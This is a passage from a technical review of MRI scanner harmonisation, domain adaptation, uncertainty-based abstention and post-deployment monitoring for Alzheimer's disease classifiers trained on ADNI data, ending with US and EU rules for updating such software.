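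y_ComBat = (σ_v / δ*_iv) · (z_ijv − γ*_iv) + α_v + X_ij · β_v

ComBat corrects each measurement separately, but scanners also change the correlations between measurements, and a classifier can detect those changes. Hu and colleagues describe an extension called CovBat, which also adjusts these correlations and did better than existing methods on ADNI's cortical measurements.

### Following one person through an upgrade

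Ordinary ComBat treats two scans of the same woman as scans of two people. Longitudinal ComBat adds a term for each person, η_jv, which captures how far that person's measurement usually lies from what age, sex and diagnosis predict:

y_ijv(t) = α_v + X_j(t) · β_v + η_jv + γ_iv + δ_iv · ε_ijv(t)

In an invented example, a site scans a man and a woman with AD. The man's hippocampi measure 4.0 ml in total and the woman's 5.0 ml. The man leaves the study, the site upgrades its scanner, and a year later the woman's hippocampi measure 4.9 ml. Data from sites that kept their scanners suggest a loss of 0.2 ml a year.

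| Method | Estimated effect of the upgrade | Woman's corrected second volume | Her apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 4.9 ml | 0.1 ml |
| Ordinary ComBat | +0.6 ml | 4.3 ml | 0.7 ml |
| Longitudinal ComBat | +0.1 ml | 4.8 ml | 0.2 ml |

Ordinary ComBat starts from the pre-upgrade average of 4.5 ml and predicts 4.3 ml a year later. The later measurement is 4.9 ml, so ComBat attributes the 0.6 ml difference to the scanner. Most of that difference arises because the man is missing from the later data. Adding a term for each person compares the woman's later measurement with her own earlier one. The prediction for her is 4.8 ml, so the upgrade added 0.1 ml.

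The table leaves out pooling and the scale factor, and it keeps the old scanner as the reference, whereas ComBat moves measurements from both scanners towards a shared average. The method also pulls each person's term slightly towards zero. If 97% of the variation comes from real differences between people, as Medawar and colleagues found for the right hippocampus, the estimated shift would be 0.115 ml instead of 0.1 ml. An error in the expected loss would matter more. If the woman really lost 0.3 ml, the upgrade must have added 0.2 ml, and the method removed only half of it.

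Desai, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonization of Longitudinal Multi‐Scanner Neuroimaging Data With Nonlinear Biological Associations*, found another weakness in longitudinal ComBat, which assumes that age has a straight-line effect. When they simulated measurements that followed a curve and did not vary by scanner, the method introduced false scanner effects. They applied their own version, which fits curves, to 20 brain regions in 504 people from ADNI and a Baltimore study of healthy ageing. Before correction, 13 regions differed significantly between the studies, and afterwards none did. But they acknowledge that some of the difference they removed could have been biological, because ADNI selects for cognitive impairment and the Baltimore study for health.

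Longitudinal ComBat is also hard to use in practice with a classifier because, according to *Site effects how-to and when*, the existing software cannot learn a correction from one group and apply it to new people, even those imaged on the same scanners.

### Changing the images themselves

For a classifier that works on voxels, the correction has to be applied to the images rather than to volumes measured from them. The simplest correction is intensity normalisation, which puts every scan on the same brightness scale. A common version subtracts the scan's average brightness from each voxel and divides the result by the scan's standard deviation. A voxel of 500 in a scan with an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 100 becomes 1, as does a voxel of 1,500 in a scan with an average of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 300.

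Normalizing each scan by its average brightness needs no information about the scanner, so it works on any new scan, but it does not restore lost sharpness or contrast between tissues. It can also slightly distort the signal of disease, because a shrunken brain has more dark fluid, which lowers the average and makes the same tissue come out brighter. A more elaborate method, RAVEL, identifies patterns of brightness in voxels that should be unrelated to the disease and removes them from the whole image. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which RAVEL followed by ComBat removed more of the scanner differences.

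Translation networks alter a scan to look as if it came from another scanner. In a generative adversarial network, a generator alters the image while a discriminator learns to distinguish altered images from real ones made on the target scanner, and the two improve by competing. If the same people were scanned on both machines, training can also penalise any difference between the generated image and the person's real scan from the target scanner. Without such pairs, the generated image only has to look typical of the target scanner.

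### Making 1.5T scans look like 3T

Zhou and colleagues trained such a network on ADNI1's paired scans. They split the 151 people who had both 1.5T and 3T scans into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The generator took a 1.5T scan and produced a map of changes to add to it so that the result would look like a 3T scan. At the same time, they trained another network to separate AD from CN in the generated images. They also used its errors to adjust the generator so that the images would be easy to diagnose.

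For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the same people's original 1.5T scans. They tested both classifiers on other ADNI participants, on 107 people from AIBL, and on 565 from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC). The figures are averages over 25 training runs.

| Test data | AUC, original | AUC, generated | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
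| ADNI | 0.907 | 0.932 | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| AIBL | 0.934 | 0.940 | 88.7% | 92.9% |
| NACC | 0.870 | 0.907 | 81.6% | 84.3% |

AUC rose in all three groups, although accuracy in ADNI fell slightly. The gain on NACC is the most convincing, since that group is large and its scans follow no single protocol. AIBL had only 14 people with AD, so its rise in sensitivity from 63% to 71% means about one more patient was detected. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between training runs, not between patients, so they make the gains look more certain than they are.

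It is also unclear whether the gain came from the 3T style. When Zhou and colleagues trained the generator without the classifier's errors, classification on ADNI and NACC was worse with the resulting images, so the diagnostic labels contributed to the gain. The generated images also had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the real 3T scans they were supposed to imitate. They calculated this ratio as average brightness divided by the standard deviation within a slice, so an image with less contrast can score higher.

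Every test image began as a 1.5T scan. The study therefore supports the idea that old scans can be made more useful, but it did not test whether a classifier trained on generated images works on real 3T scans from later phases. That experiment would be directly relevant to ADNI's change of field strength.

### Does harmonisation improve classification?

Developers often judge harmonisation by whether a program can still identify the scanner afterwards. *DeepComBat*, which replaces ComBat's regression with a neural network, left little trace of the scanner manufacturer in measurements from 663 ADNI1 participants while keeping biological information. Keeping that information is essential, because replacing every measurement with the same number would also hide the scanner.

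Nieto and colleagues tested the effect on diagnosis more directly. They took two ADNI sites, chose equal numbers of patients (MCI or dementia) and controls at each, and trained classifiers on cortical and other thickness measurements. AUC was 0.71 without harmonisation and with every form of it they tried. They also found no meaningful benefit in predicting age, sex or survival in intensive care, as long as the outcome was unrelated to the site. This agrees with the earlier ADNI result that correcting for manufacturer and field strength barely changed classification errors.

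Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026) report a more favourable result in *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, a draft that still has placeholders for some references. They developed a version of ComBat that accounts for where voxels lie in the brain and applied it to 2,108 scans from 818 ADNI1 participants at 58 sites. Before correction, average cortical thickness differed between scanners in 92% of voxels. After correction with either ordinary ComBat or the new version, it differed in under 0.5%. The new version also significantly improved the prediction of AD.

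But the correction preserved differences related to diagnosis, and it was applied to the test scans too. Cognitive scores are a fairer test because Reinhardt and colleagues left them out of the correction. The new version beat ordinary ComBat on one score at every visit, on another only at the first visit, and on a third not at all. The longitudinal versions did not improve on uncorrected data. Cognitive scores are closely related to diagnosis, however, so this test is not entirely independent of the correction either.

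Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, tried a network that splits each scan into a map of anatomy and a code for its appearance. They trained AD classifiers on ADNI's Siemens scans and tested them on its GE scans. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 with the anatomy maps and 0.60 with the raw images, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain within a single scanner was larger, about 12%, and significant, so the maps may help for some reason other than removing scanner differences, such as being simpler to learn from.

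High accuracy on pooled data is weaker evidence that a method has removed scanner differences. In *Reducing variations in multi-center Alzheimer's disease classification with convolutional adversarial autoencoder*, Cobbinah, Sorg and colleagues (2022) used a network that compresses each scan into a short code and rebuilds it in what they call a common space. Their classifier reached 91.8% accuracy in separating AD from healthy controls in data from ADNI1, GO and 2. They split the data by person but not by scanner or phase, so scans from the same scanner or phase could appear in both the training and test sets. The network's training objective also doesn't distinguish scanner differences from anatomical ones.

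Harmonisation can also do harm when there is little to correct. *Comparison of ComBat harmonization methods for longitudinal magnetic resonance imaging data* found no apparent scanner differences in the original structural MRI measurements of 23 people scanned on more than one scanner, but harmonisation could create such differences. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging*, probably a fuller account of the same project, is more positive about the methods overall. It notes that most studies don't scan the same volunteers on different scanners, so their researchers cannot know whether a scanner effect exists and may harmonise "just in case".

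### When scanner and diagnosis are correlated

ComBat poses the greatest risk of removing real disease differences when patients and controls were mostly scanned on different machines, as can happen when ADNI phases are pooled. Suppose hippocampal volume averages 5.0 ml in controls and 4.0 ml in patients, and two scanners measure it identically. Scanner A has 100 patients and 10 controls, and scanner B has 10 patients and 100 controls, so their averages are 4.09 and 4.91 ml. If ComBat is run without the diagnoses, it treats the whole 0.82 ml gap as a scanner effect and shifts both averages to the midpoint. This reduces the difference between a typical patient on A and a typical control on B from 1.0 ml to 0.18 ml (4.41 versus 4.59 ml).

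Nieto and colleagues created this situation with real ADNI data, using the same numbers of people at two sites. The last row of the table is calculated from those numbers, for a rule that ignores the brain data and labels everyone at the first site a patient.

| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 0.81 | 73.7% |
| ComBat without diagnosis | 0.64 | 60.2% |
| ComBat with everyone's diagnosis, including test cases | 0.84 | 76.4% |
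| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 77.3% |
| Site alone | 0.91 | 90.9% |

The usual reply is to list diagnosis among the characteristics to preserve. This rescues the signal, but correcting a new scan then requires the diagnosis that the classifier is supposed to predict. ComBat's formula shows how the answer gets in. If β is the effect of AD on the measurement, labelling a person AD instead of CN changes the corrected value by:

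β · (1 − 1/δ)

If the estimated effect of AD on volume is β = −1.0 ml and the scanner's scale factor is δ = 1.25, harmonisation makes the volume from the same scan 0.2 ml smaller when the person is labelled AD. A classifier can use this difference to infer the label. If δ is exactly one, the label no longer changes the measurement in this way, but the labels of test cases can still influence the estimated scanner shifts if researchers harmonise all the data together.

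Preserving diagnosis is reasonable in a study that compares groups. *Multimodal network alterations in diagnosis-age-defined early- and late-onset Alzheimer’s disease*, an ADNI study, preserved it while correcting functional and diffusion MRI for phase, manufacturer and protocol. Using such data in a classifier would be a mistake. Correcting for phase is also risky because the later phases included milder MCI cases, with healthier brains. Even with diagnosis preserved, ComBat could treat that difference as an effect of the newer scanners.

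PrettYharmonize, the method that Nieto and colleagues propose, does not need the real labels of the test cases, so they cannot leak. It corrects each test case once as if it were a patient and once as if it were a control, makes a prediction from each version, and combines the two predictions with a second trained model. Its score in the table is still hard to interpret, because site and diagnosis were linked in the same way in the test and training cases, and a method could gain by using that link. On simulated data containing only site effects, its balanced accuracy was 52 to 59%, against 75 to 83% without harmonisation, so it removed most of the shortcut but perhaps not all. A fairer test would reverse the link in the test data.

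Another approach is to estimate the correction from healthy controls only and then apply it to everyone. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*, a study of autism, explains that including patients can weaken the differences between patients and controls. A correction estimated from controls needs no diagnosis term, but it does need enough controls on every scanner, and the first site above barely has enough with ten. It also assumes that a scanner affects measurements of a shrunken hippocampus in the same way as those of a healthy one.

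Harmonising before splitting the data lets test scans influence the correction, even if the correction uses no labels. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* tested this with 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites and with simulated data, and showed that it leads to overestimated performance, most clearly in the simulations with small sites. Estimating the correction from the training data alone, within each round of testing, avoids the problem.

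### A scanner with no earlier data

Fitting ComBat on the training data and applying it to the test data fails if the test scans come from a scanner absent from the training data, because ComBat has no estimate of that scanner's additive (γ) or multiplicative (δ) effects. According to Brainder (2026), its functions for this procedure do not work when a whole site or scanner is left out. A time-split test in ADNI will often leave a scanner out of the training data.

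Xin and colleagues' method keeps the averages and the effects of age, sex and diagnosis estimated from the original scanners, and uses a few scans from a new scanner to estimate only its shift and scale. They tested it by leaving out each of 64 ADNI sites in turn, with 3 to 20 people per site, and report results close to those of ordinary ComBat even with fewer than five people. Because the method approximates what ComBat would do with all the data, it also reproduces any mistakes ComBat would make.

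Estimates from so few people are likely to be wrong. If hippocampal volume has a standard deviation of 0.6 ml among people of the same age, sex and diagnosis, the average of four people has a standard error of 0.3 ml, three times the upgrade effect in the example above. Pooling across regions makes the estimate less variable but cannot recover a shift specific to the hippocampus. If the original model included diagnosis, the method also needs diagnoses for the new site's first volunteers, who could all be healthy controls.

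Another method, NeuroHarmony, predicts the correction from measures of image quality, so it does not need scans of a group of people from the new scanner. But Xin and colleagues note that its developers validated it only in healthy people. Scanning a few travelling volunteers on the old and new machines would estimate the scanner difference more directly, but this is expensive, and impossible once the old machine is gone.

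### Invented anatomy

A translation network can produce a realistic image that misrepresents the person's brain, especially when it is trained without paired scans. If most of the 1.5T group has AD and most of the 3T group is healthy, the generator can make its images look more typical of 3T by shrinking the ventricles or filling in lost tissue. ComBat has a similar problem when diagnosis is correlated with scanner. Balancing diagnoses across the groups before training should reduce the risk.

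Avci and colleagues found that one earlier translation network sometimes gave the fluid in the ventricles an implausible brightness, and another blurred detail and left grid-like marks. They also used translated scans from other hospitals to outline white matter damage. Both earlier networks made the outlines substantially worse in several cases. With their own network, the outlines were generally as good as or better than those from the untranslated scans, which is evidence that translation can preserve signs of disease. However, these were not T1 scans, and they came from hospitals that were not in the networks' training data.

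Zhou and colleagues' paired scans limit the problem, because training penalised differences from the person's real 3T scan. But training also used the classifier's errors to reward any change that made AD easier to recognise, whether or not it was anatomically accurate. They checked the generated images with general measures of quality, two of which come from work on photographs. A better check would be to measure the hippocampus in each generated image and in the same person's real 3T scan, which is already possible with ADNI1's pairs.

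## Updating models and flagging unfamiliar scans

Harmonisation alters the scans to suit the classifier, but developers can also change the classifier itself. They can train it to handle scanners absent from its training data, update it as new scans arrive, or set it to give no prediction when a scan looks unfamiliar.

### Training for unseen scanners

Domain generalisation means training a classifier to work on data from sources absent from its training set. When only one source is available, researchers usually alter the training scans, or the network's internal features, to imitate the differences that new scanners might introduce.

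One such method, MixStyle, works on the maps of local patterns that a convolutional network computes along the way. A change in contrast or noise tends to shift a map's average μ and standard deviation σ. MixStyle therefore replaces them with a blend of the scan's own values and those of another training scan:

x_mixed = σ_mix · (x − μ) / σ + μ_mix, where μ_mix = λ · μ + (1 − λ) · μ′

Here μ′ is the other scan's average, λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and σ_mix is blended the same way. If one map averages 2 and the other averages 4, λ = 0.5 gives an average of 3. The pattern of high and low values stays the same, so the network should learn to rely on the pattern and ignore the overall level. But the blended average always lies between the averages of two training scans. If 1.5T scans give averages from 2 to 4 and 3T scans give 6, blending ADNI1's 1.5T scans can't produce an average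 of 6 for the network to train on.

Batool and colleagues added a term based on skewness, a measure of how lopsided the values in a map are. This term makes the maps more than simple blends. They trained on NACC ten times, each time from a different random starting point. The table gives average macro-F1.

| Test cohort | Plain network | Extended MixStyle |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.487 | 0.513 |
| AIBL | 0.557 | 0.609 |
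| OASIS-3 | 0.505 | 0.539 |

The gains on ADNI and AIBL were statistically significant, but the gain on OASIS-3 was not after correction for multiple comparisons. All three gains were modest compared with the random variation between training runs. On ADNI, the plain network scored from 0.444 to 0.523 depending on its random starting point.

That luck also affects their comparison with eleven other methods, in which they trained each method three times. All eleven, including the original MixStyle, scored below the plain network on ADNI. But the plain network's three runs happened to include its two best out of ten, and five of the eleven methods beat its ten-run average. So the comparison doesn't prove that these methods do harm, though it gives little reason to expect them to help much.

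Batool, Ozkan and Aptoula (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization for Alzheimer's Detection from 3D MRIs with Pseudo-Morphological Augmentations*, imitated differences between brains rather than between scanners. Their method uses trainable versions of two standard operations, erosion and dilation. Erosion replaces each voxel with the darkest one nearby, which widens the dark fluid spaces much as atrophy does. Dilation uses the brightest one nearby, which narrows them. They used these operations to make AD scans look more advanced and CN scans look healthier, and they report better generalisation than baseline networks across NACC, ADNI and AIBL.

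This adds variety mostly at the extremes, whereas ADNI's later phases recruited more mild cases. Each diagnosis also gets its own operation, so a network could learn to use traces of the operation as a new shortcut.

### Learning from a few new scans

If some later scans already have diagnoses, developers can train on them directly. *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations* (Wang, Erus and colleagues, 2023) first measured how much groups of participants differed, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy was 0.26 between ADNI1 and ADNI2/3, compared with 0.17 between women and men and 0.42 between people under 65 and people over 80. The data included cognitive scores and genetic factors as well as MRI measurements, so the 0.26 reflects changes in both recruitment and scanners.

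They then trained on all the data from one group plus 10% of the data from the target group, giving the two parts different weights. In general form, such training minimises:

(1 − α) · L_old + α · L_new

L_old and L_new are the average losses on the two parts. With 1,000 old scans, 50 new ones and α = 0.3, each new scan counts almost nine times as much as an old one. This keeps the new scans from having too little influence, but a large α would let the peculiarities of 50 people dominate training.

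The AUC for AD exceeded 0.95 in every target group, and was sometimes higher than after training on the whole target group. However, clinicians use cognitive scores to make the diagnosis, so a classifier that uses only the MRI scan should not be expected to do as well. Without adaptation, a neural network in the same study trained on people over 80 had an AUC of 0.825 on people under 65, compared with 0.935 for one trained on the younger group.

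In *Adapting to evolving MRI data*, Turrisi, Pati and colleagues (2025) considered a developer who has plenty of 1.5T scans but only 80 at 3T. Their three-dimensional convolutional network reached 63% accuracy when trained on the 80 scans alone. They then used transfer learning, in which a network starts from weights learned on other data and continues training on the new data. Starting from weights learned on 1.5T scans raised accuracy to 99%. For developers with no old scans, they also tested networks first trained on everyday photographs, which reached up to 83%. They report this as a gain of up to 12 percentage points, which implies a baseline of 71% rather than 63%, so the two comparisons may have used different baselines.

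A gain of 36 points is far larger than other work suggests. Dhinagar, Thomopoulos and colleagues found that pretraining improved AD classification by 2.8% when they used all of their ADNI training data and by 7.7% when they used little of it (*Evaluation of transfer learning methods for detecting Alzheimer’s disease with brain MRI*, 2023).

Leakage is one possible explanation. An earlier study with the same first author, *The effect of data augmentation and 3D-CNN depth on Alzheimer's Disease detection*, used 550 scans at 1.5T and 80 at 3T, all from ADNI1. ADNI1 also scanned its 3T volunteers at 1.5T. The 2025 study may or may not have used the same scans. If it did, its network may have been trained on some people's 1.5T scans and diagnoses, then tested on the same people's 3T scans. That would inflate its accuracy, as in Fung and colleagues' experiment.

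Some methods need new scans but no new diagnoses. *UTLAM* (2025) adapts a classifier between ADNI and AIBL by using the classifier's own predictions on the new scans as provisional labels. Training on these labels can reinforce the classifier's mistakes, for example if it wrongly labels many 3T scans as CN.

### Continual learning and forgetting

A classifier in long-term use might need many updates. Continual learning means training on data that arrive in stages, usually without keeping all the earlier data. Its main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data changes the weights that suited the old data, and performance on the old data drops sharply. For example, a classifier updated on 3T scans might fail at a clinic that still uses a 1.5T scanner.

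Researchers can limit forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, training the updated network to reproduce the old one's outputs, adding new parts to the network while freezing the old ones, or mixing a sample of old scans into each update. For ADNI, the simplest solution is to retrain on all the scans, because the old ones are still available. Continual learning is more useful to hospitals that cannot keep or share their scans.

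Shah and colleagues' method, R-MDN, addresses a related problem: the link between diagnosis and confounders such as age can change from one stage to the next. R-MDN removes unwanted effects from the network's internal features during training, whereas ComBat removes them from the measurements before training.

Write z for one feature, c for the confounder and y for the diagnosis. Shah and colleagues first fit a regression:

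z = c · β_c + y · β_y + r

They then subtract only the confounder's part, so the next layer receives z − c · β_c. This keeps both the part related to the diagnosis and the remainder r.

Including the diagnosis in the regression separates the effects of age from those of the disease. Suppose a feature increases by 0.10 for each year over 70 and is 0.50 higher in people with AD. The data contain three CN participants aged 70, 70 and 80, and three AD patients aged 70, 80 and 80. A regression on age alone gives an effect of 0.117 a year, because more of the older people have AD. Subtracting that effect reduces the difference between AD and CN from 0.50 to 0.44. With the diagnosis included, the regression gives the correct age effect of 0.10 a year, and subtracting it preserves the full difference of 0.50.

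An ordinary regression would need all the scans at once. R-MDN uses recursive least squares, which updates the coefficients from each new scan and a running summary of earlier ones. Let v hold the new scan's confounder and diagnosis, let β hold the two coefficients, and let P be the inverse of the sum of v · vᵀ over all earlier scans. The update is:

P_new = P − (P · v · vᵀ · P) / (1 + vᵀ · P · v)

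β_new = β + P_new · v · (z − vᵀ · β)

The bracket in the second line is the prediction error. For example, suppose we leave out the diagnosis and measure age from 70, the squared ages so far add up to 900, and β is 0.10. A new scan from an 80-year-old has a feature value of 1.5, but the regression predicts 1.0. The correction is 10 × 0.5 / (900 + 100) = 0.005, so β becomes 0.105. Refitting the regression on all the scans would give the same value.

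R-MDN can do this for every feature and at several layers, which lets it remove nonlinear relationships in the original image. It also works in vision transformers, which earlier methods were poorly suited to because they needed statistics from a whole batch of scans. In simulated data, its accuracy stayed steady as Shah and colleagues gradually removed the confounder from the test images. On ADNI, it weakened the features' link with age and sex.

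The method requires the confounder's value for every scan, and the diagnosis for every scan used in an update. A new patient's scan needs only the confounder, because the formula's subtraction doesn't use β_y. Age and sex are easy to obtain. Scanner details such as the head coil could also serve as confounders, but their effects can't be subtracted if they weren't recorded. Like ComBat, the method cannot estimate the effect of a scanner absent from the training data, and it works poorly when scanner and diagnosis are closely correlated.

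Recursive least squares can also be slow to adapt to change, because it gives old and new scans equal weight. If the effect of age on a feature doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 after 1,000 scans, another 100 scans with a similar spread of ages would move the estimate only to about 0.11. The features also change as the network learns, so the running totals mix values from older and newer versions of the network. Shah and colleagues treat these totals as an approximation and found them reliable in practice.

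### Ensembles and abstention

A classifier can also abstain, passing a scan to a person instead of labelling it. This requires a measure of uncertainty. One common approach is to compare the predictions of an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different starting points or on different samples of the data. Bayesian methods such as Hoffmann and Klein's compare predictions under many plausible settings of a network's weights.

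Suppose ten networks each give a man a 60% chance of having AD. They agree that his case is hard. For a woman, five networks say 95% and five say 5%. Each is confident, but they have learned different things about scans like hers. Researchers call the uncertainty in the man's case aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the case itself, and the disagreement in the woman's case epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in what the networks have learned. If p_m is the probability from network m, the two parts add up:

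total variance = average of p_m · (1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

This gives 0.24 + 0 for the man and 0.05 + 0.20 for the woman. The totals are almost equal, but only the woman's result suggests an unfamiliar scan. More training data might help with her scan, and another test might help with his.

### A hospital classifier tested on later scans

In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2022) tested abstention across time. They trained a network called MUCRAN on 17,076 brain scans taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1995 and 2018, and tested it on scans from 2019 to 2021.

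In MUCRAN, an encoder turns the scan into features, and a second part uses them to try to predict the diagnosis and 11 confounders, including age, sex and scanner settings. The encoder learns to produce features that predict the diagnosis but not the confounders. Ten such networks classify each scan, and the system abstains if their average probability for the most likely label is below 90%.

The age-matched rows below use equal numbers of people with and without AD, all over 55. The plain network was trained only to predict the diagnosis, and was also run as an ensemble.

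| Test scans, 2019–2021 | Network | Accuracy, all scans | Accuracy, scans kept | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | MUCRAN | 75.8% | 92.5% | 63% |
| All ages | Plain | 77.4% | 87.7% | 47% |
| Age-matched | MUCRAN | 64.9% | 84.6% | 58% |
| Age-matched | Plain | 63.3% | 72.5% | 42% |

Removing the confounders made little difference to accuracy when the networks had to label every scan. MUCRAN did much better when both networks could abstain, but it also abstained more often. In the age-matched sample, it labelled 117 people and got about 18 wrong, while the plain network labelled 160 and got about 44 wrong. A fairer comparison would have both networks label the same share of scans.

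Based on the published figures, MUCRAN classified only about half of the excluded age-matched scans correctly, which is no better than a coin toss, so excluding them was the right choice. But a clinic would need another way to diagnose 58% of the age-matched patients.

Results were worse at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where MUCRAN's accuracy before exclusions on age-matched scans was 57.0% for those made before 2019 and 55.3% for later ones. Both are close to chance, so the change of hospital seems to have mattered more than the change of period. Leming and colleagues used all the pre-2019 scans from Massachusetts General for training, so they have no comparable score for that hospital's earlier scans and cannot show how much accuracy fell there over time.

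### From ADNI to OASIS-3

Three studies from 2026 tested how the confidence of models trained on ADNI changes on OASIS-3 data. In *AdaptAD*, Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision transformer, originally trained on photographs, to classify scans as CN, MCI or AD, and fixed every detail before testing on OASIS-3. In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) compared seven models that combine MRI measurements with genetic and other data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) predicted the diagnosis at a person's next visit from earlier measurements and test scores.

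| Study | Measure | ADNI | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lepcha and colleagues | Average AUC, three classes | 0.745 | 0.780 |
| Lepcha and colleagues | ECE | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues | AUC, AD against CN, seven models | 0.913–0.935 | 0.689–0.719 |
| Hariharan and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 0.883 | 0.749 |

AdaptAD ranked people slightly better on OASIS-3 than on ADNI, but its calibration error nearly quadrupled. The other nine models in the same study had calibration errors of 0.109 to 0.342 on OASIS-3. In Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues' study, every model was also less well calibrated on OASIS-3, but most stayed reasonably calibrated on AIBL.

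Lepcha and colleagues blame a difference in prevalence, because 48% of their ADNI participants had MCI or AD, compared with 26% in OASIS-3. If only prevalence had changed, multiplying a calibrated model's predicted odds of impairment by the ratio of the OASIS-3 odds to the ADNI odds, (0.26/0.74) / (0.48/0.52) = 0.38, would correct its predictions without retraining. A predicted risk of 50% would become 28%.

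But prevalence cannot fully explain the overestimated risk. When classifying people as impaired or not, four of the models overestimated the risk at every level, with an ECE of 0.24 to 0.27. Their average predicted risk must therefore have been about 50 to 53%, which is higher than the true rate in ADNI. If the healthy people and the patients had looked the same in both cohorts, the smaller share of patients in OASIS-3 should have lowered the average prediction. These models must have scored some OASIS-3 scans as more impaired than similar people's scans in ADNI, perhaps because of age or scanner differences.

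By contrast, the AD patients were milder in OASIS-3 than in ADNI, with an average MMSE score of 24.9 against 21.3. AdaptAD labelled 38% of the OASIS-3 AD patients as MCI. Correcting for prevalence would lower the predicted risk for everyone, including these patients.

### Do unfamiliar scans get high uncertainty?

Abstention protects patients from distribution shift only if unfamiliar scans make the classifier uncertain. Hariharan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that they do. Their ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high on 300 OASIS-3 patients as on ADNI, depending on the measurement, while aleatoric uncertainty changed by less than 10%.

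The rise could partly reflect the mix of diagnoses in the sample. In ADNI, epistemic uncertainty about a clinical rating was 0.12 for CN participants, 0.60 for MCI and 0.96 for dementia, and Hariharan and colleagues describe OASIS-3 as having more established dementia. A sicker sample would therefore raise epistemic uncertainty even on identical scanners. However, aleatoric uncertainty also doubles between CN and dementia, so a sicker sample should have raised it too, and for that rating it rose by only 6%. The mix of diagnoses therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the rise.

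Uncertainty also helped to locate the errors. The most uncertain 30% of records contained about 61% of the misclassified cases. If a quarter of the 300 patients were misclassified, which roughly fits the balanced accuracy, reviewers would see 90 patients and could catch 46 errors. The other 29 would go unnoticed among the remaining 210 patients, an error rate of 14%, which is no better than the model's error rate of about 12% on ADNI without review.

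Filling in missing values can make unfamiliar data look typical. OASIS-3 lacked six of the cognitive measurements that their model used, so Hariharan and colleagues substituted ADNI's averages, and they acknowledge that this probably hid some of the uncertainty. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues instead increase a prediction's uncertainty when an important type of data is missing. With this rule, their model kept 86% of cases and gained almost four percentage points in accuracy, but they tested it only on ADNI data, where abstention is least needed.

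MUCRAN's exclusions do not closely match how unfamiliar the scans are, either. It kept 37% of the later scans from its own hospital and 24% of those from Brigham and Women's, as expected, but 42% of those from other hospital systems, which should have been at least as unfamiliar as Brigham's. Its rule uses only the average probability, so it excludes both hard cases and unfamiliar ones.

Members of an ensemble can also make the same mistake. Ten networks trained on the same pooled ADNI phases may all learn that 1.5T scans tend to come from sicker people. They could then all classify a healthy person's 1.5T scan as AD with high confidence, and their agreement would reflect only their shared training data. Networks can also become more confident as an input moves further from the training range, as Hoffmann and Klein proved for time. A check on the scan itself, such as whether its scanner model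 and settings occurred in the training data, doesn't depend on the network's output and would catch some of these cases.

### Monitoring in use

In a clinic, a firm diagnosis may arrive weeks or months after the scan, and it takes years to learn whether someone with MCI will progress. Until then, a hospital can monitor the classifier's inputs, such as scanner model, software version, image contrast and patients' ages. It can also monitor outputs, such as the share of scans given each label, the average confidence and the rate of abstention. Hariharan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changes in uncertainty can reveal distribution shift in medical AI systems already in use.

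Suppose a clinic scans 200 people a month and the classifier usually labels 40 of them AD. Chance alone would keep the number between about 29 and 51 in most months, so 60 would be a clear warning. The cause could be a software update or an agreement to accept referrals from a memory specialist, and the total alone would not be enough to tell which. Breaking the figures down by scanner would help, because new referrals should affect all the scanners, while an update should affect only the updated scanner.

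A classifier's outputs can stay steady even when the population has changed. In Lepcha and colleagues' test, the average predicted risk of impairment in OASIS-3 was about the same as the true rate in ADNI, even though the true rate in OASIS-3 was lower by almost half. Monitoring only that average would not have revealed the change. Hospitals therefore also need some confirmed diagnoses, including for a random sample of the confident predictions. If doctors follow up only the scans on which the classifier abstains, they'll never discover its confident mistakes. The doctors who confirm the diagnoses should preferably not see the classifier's answer first, since it could sway them.

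### Rules for updating approved software

In the United States, manufacturers generally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic classifier could easily be such a change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

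The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation should cover the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how updates reach users. A company could, for example, plan to retrain its classifier when a new scanner model comes into use, and release the new version only if it meets targets fixed beforehand. The tests should include scans from older machines, since an update can make the classifier less accurate on them. A change outside the plan, such as using the classifier to predict progression as well as to diagnose, would normally need a new review.

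The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and they were part of the original assessment. The act also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's life.
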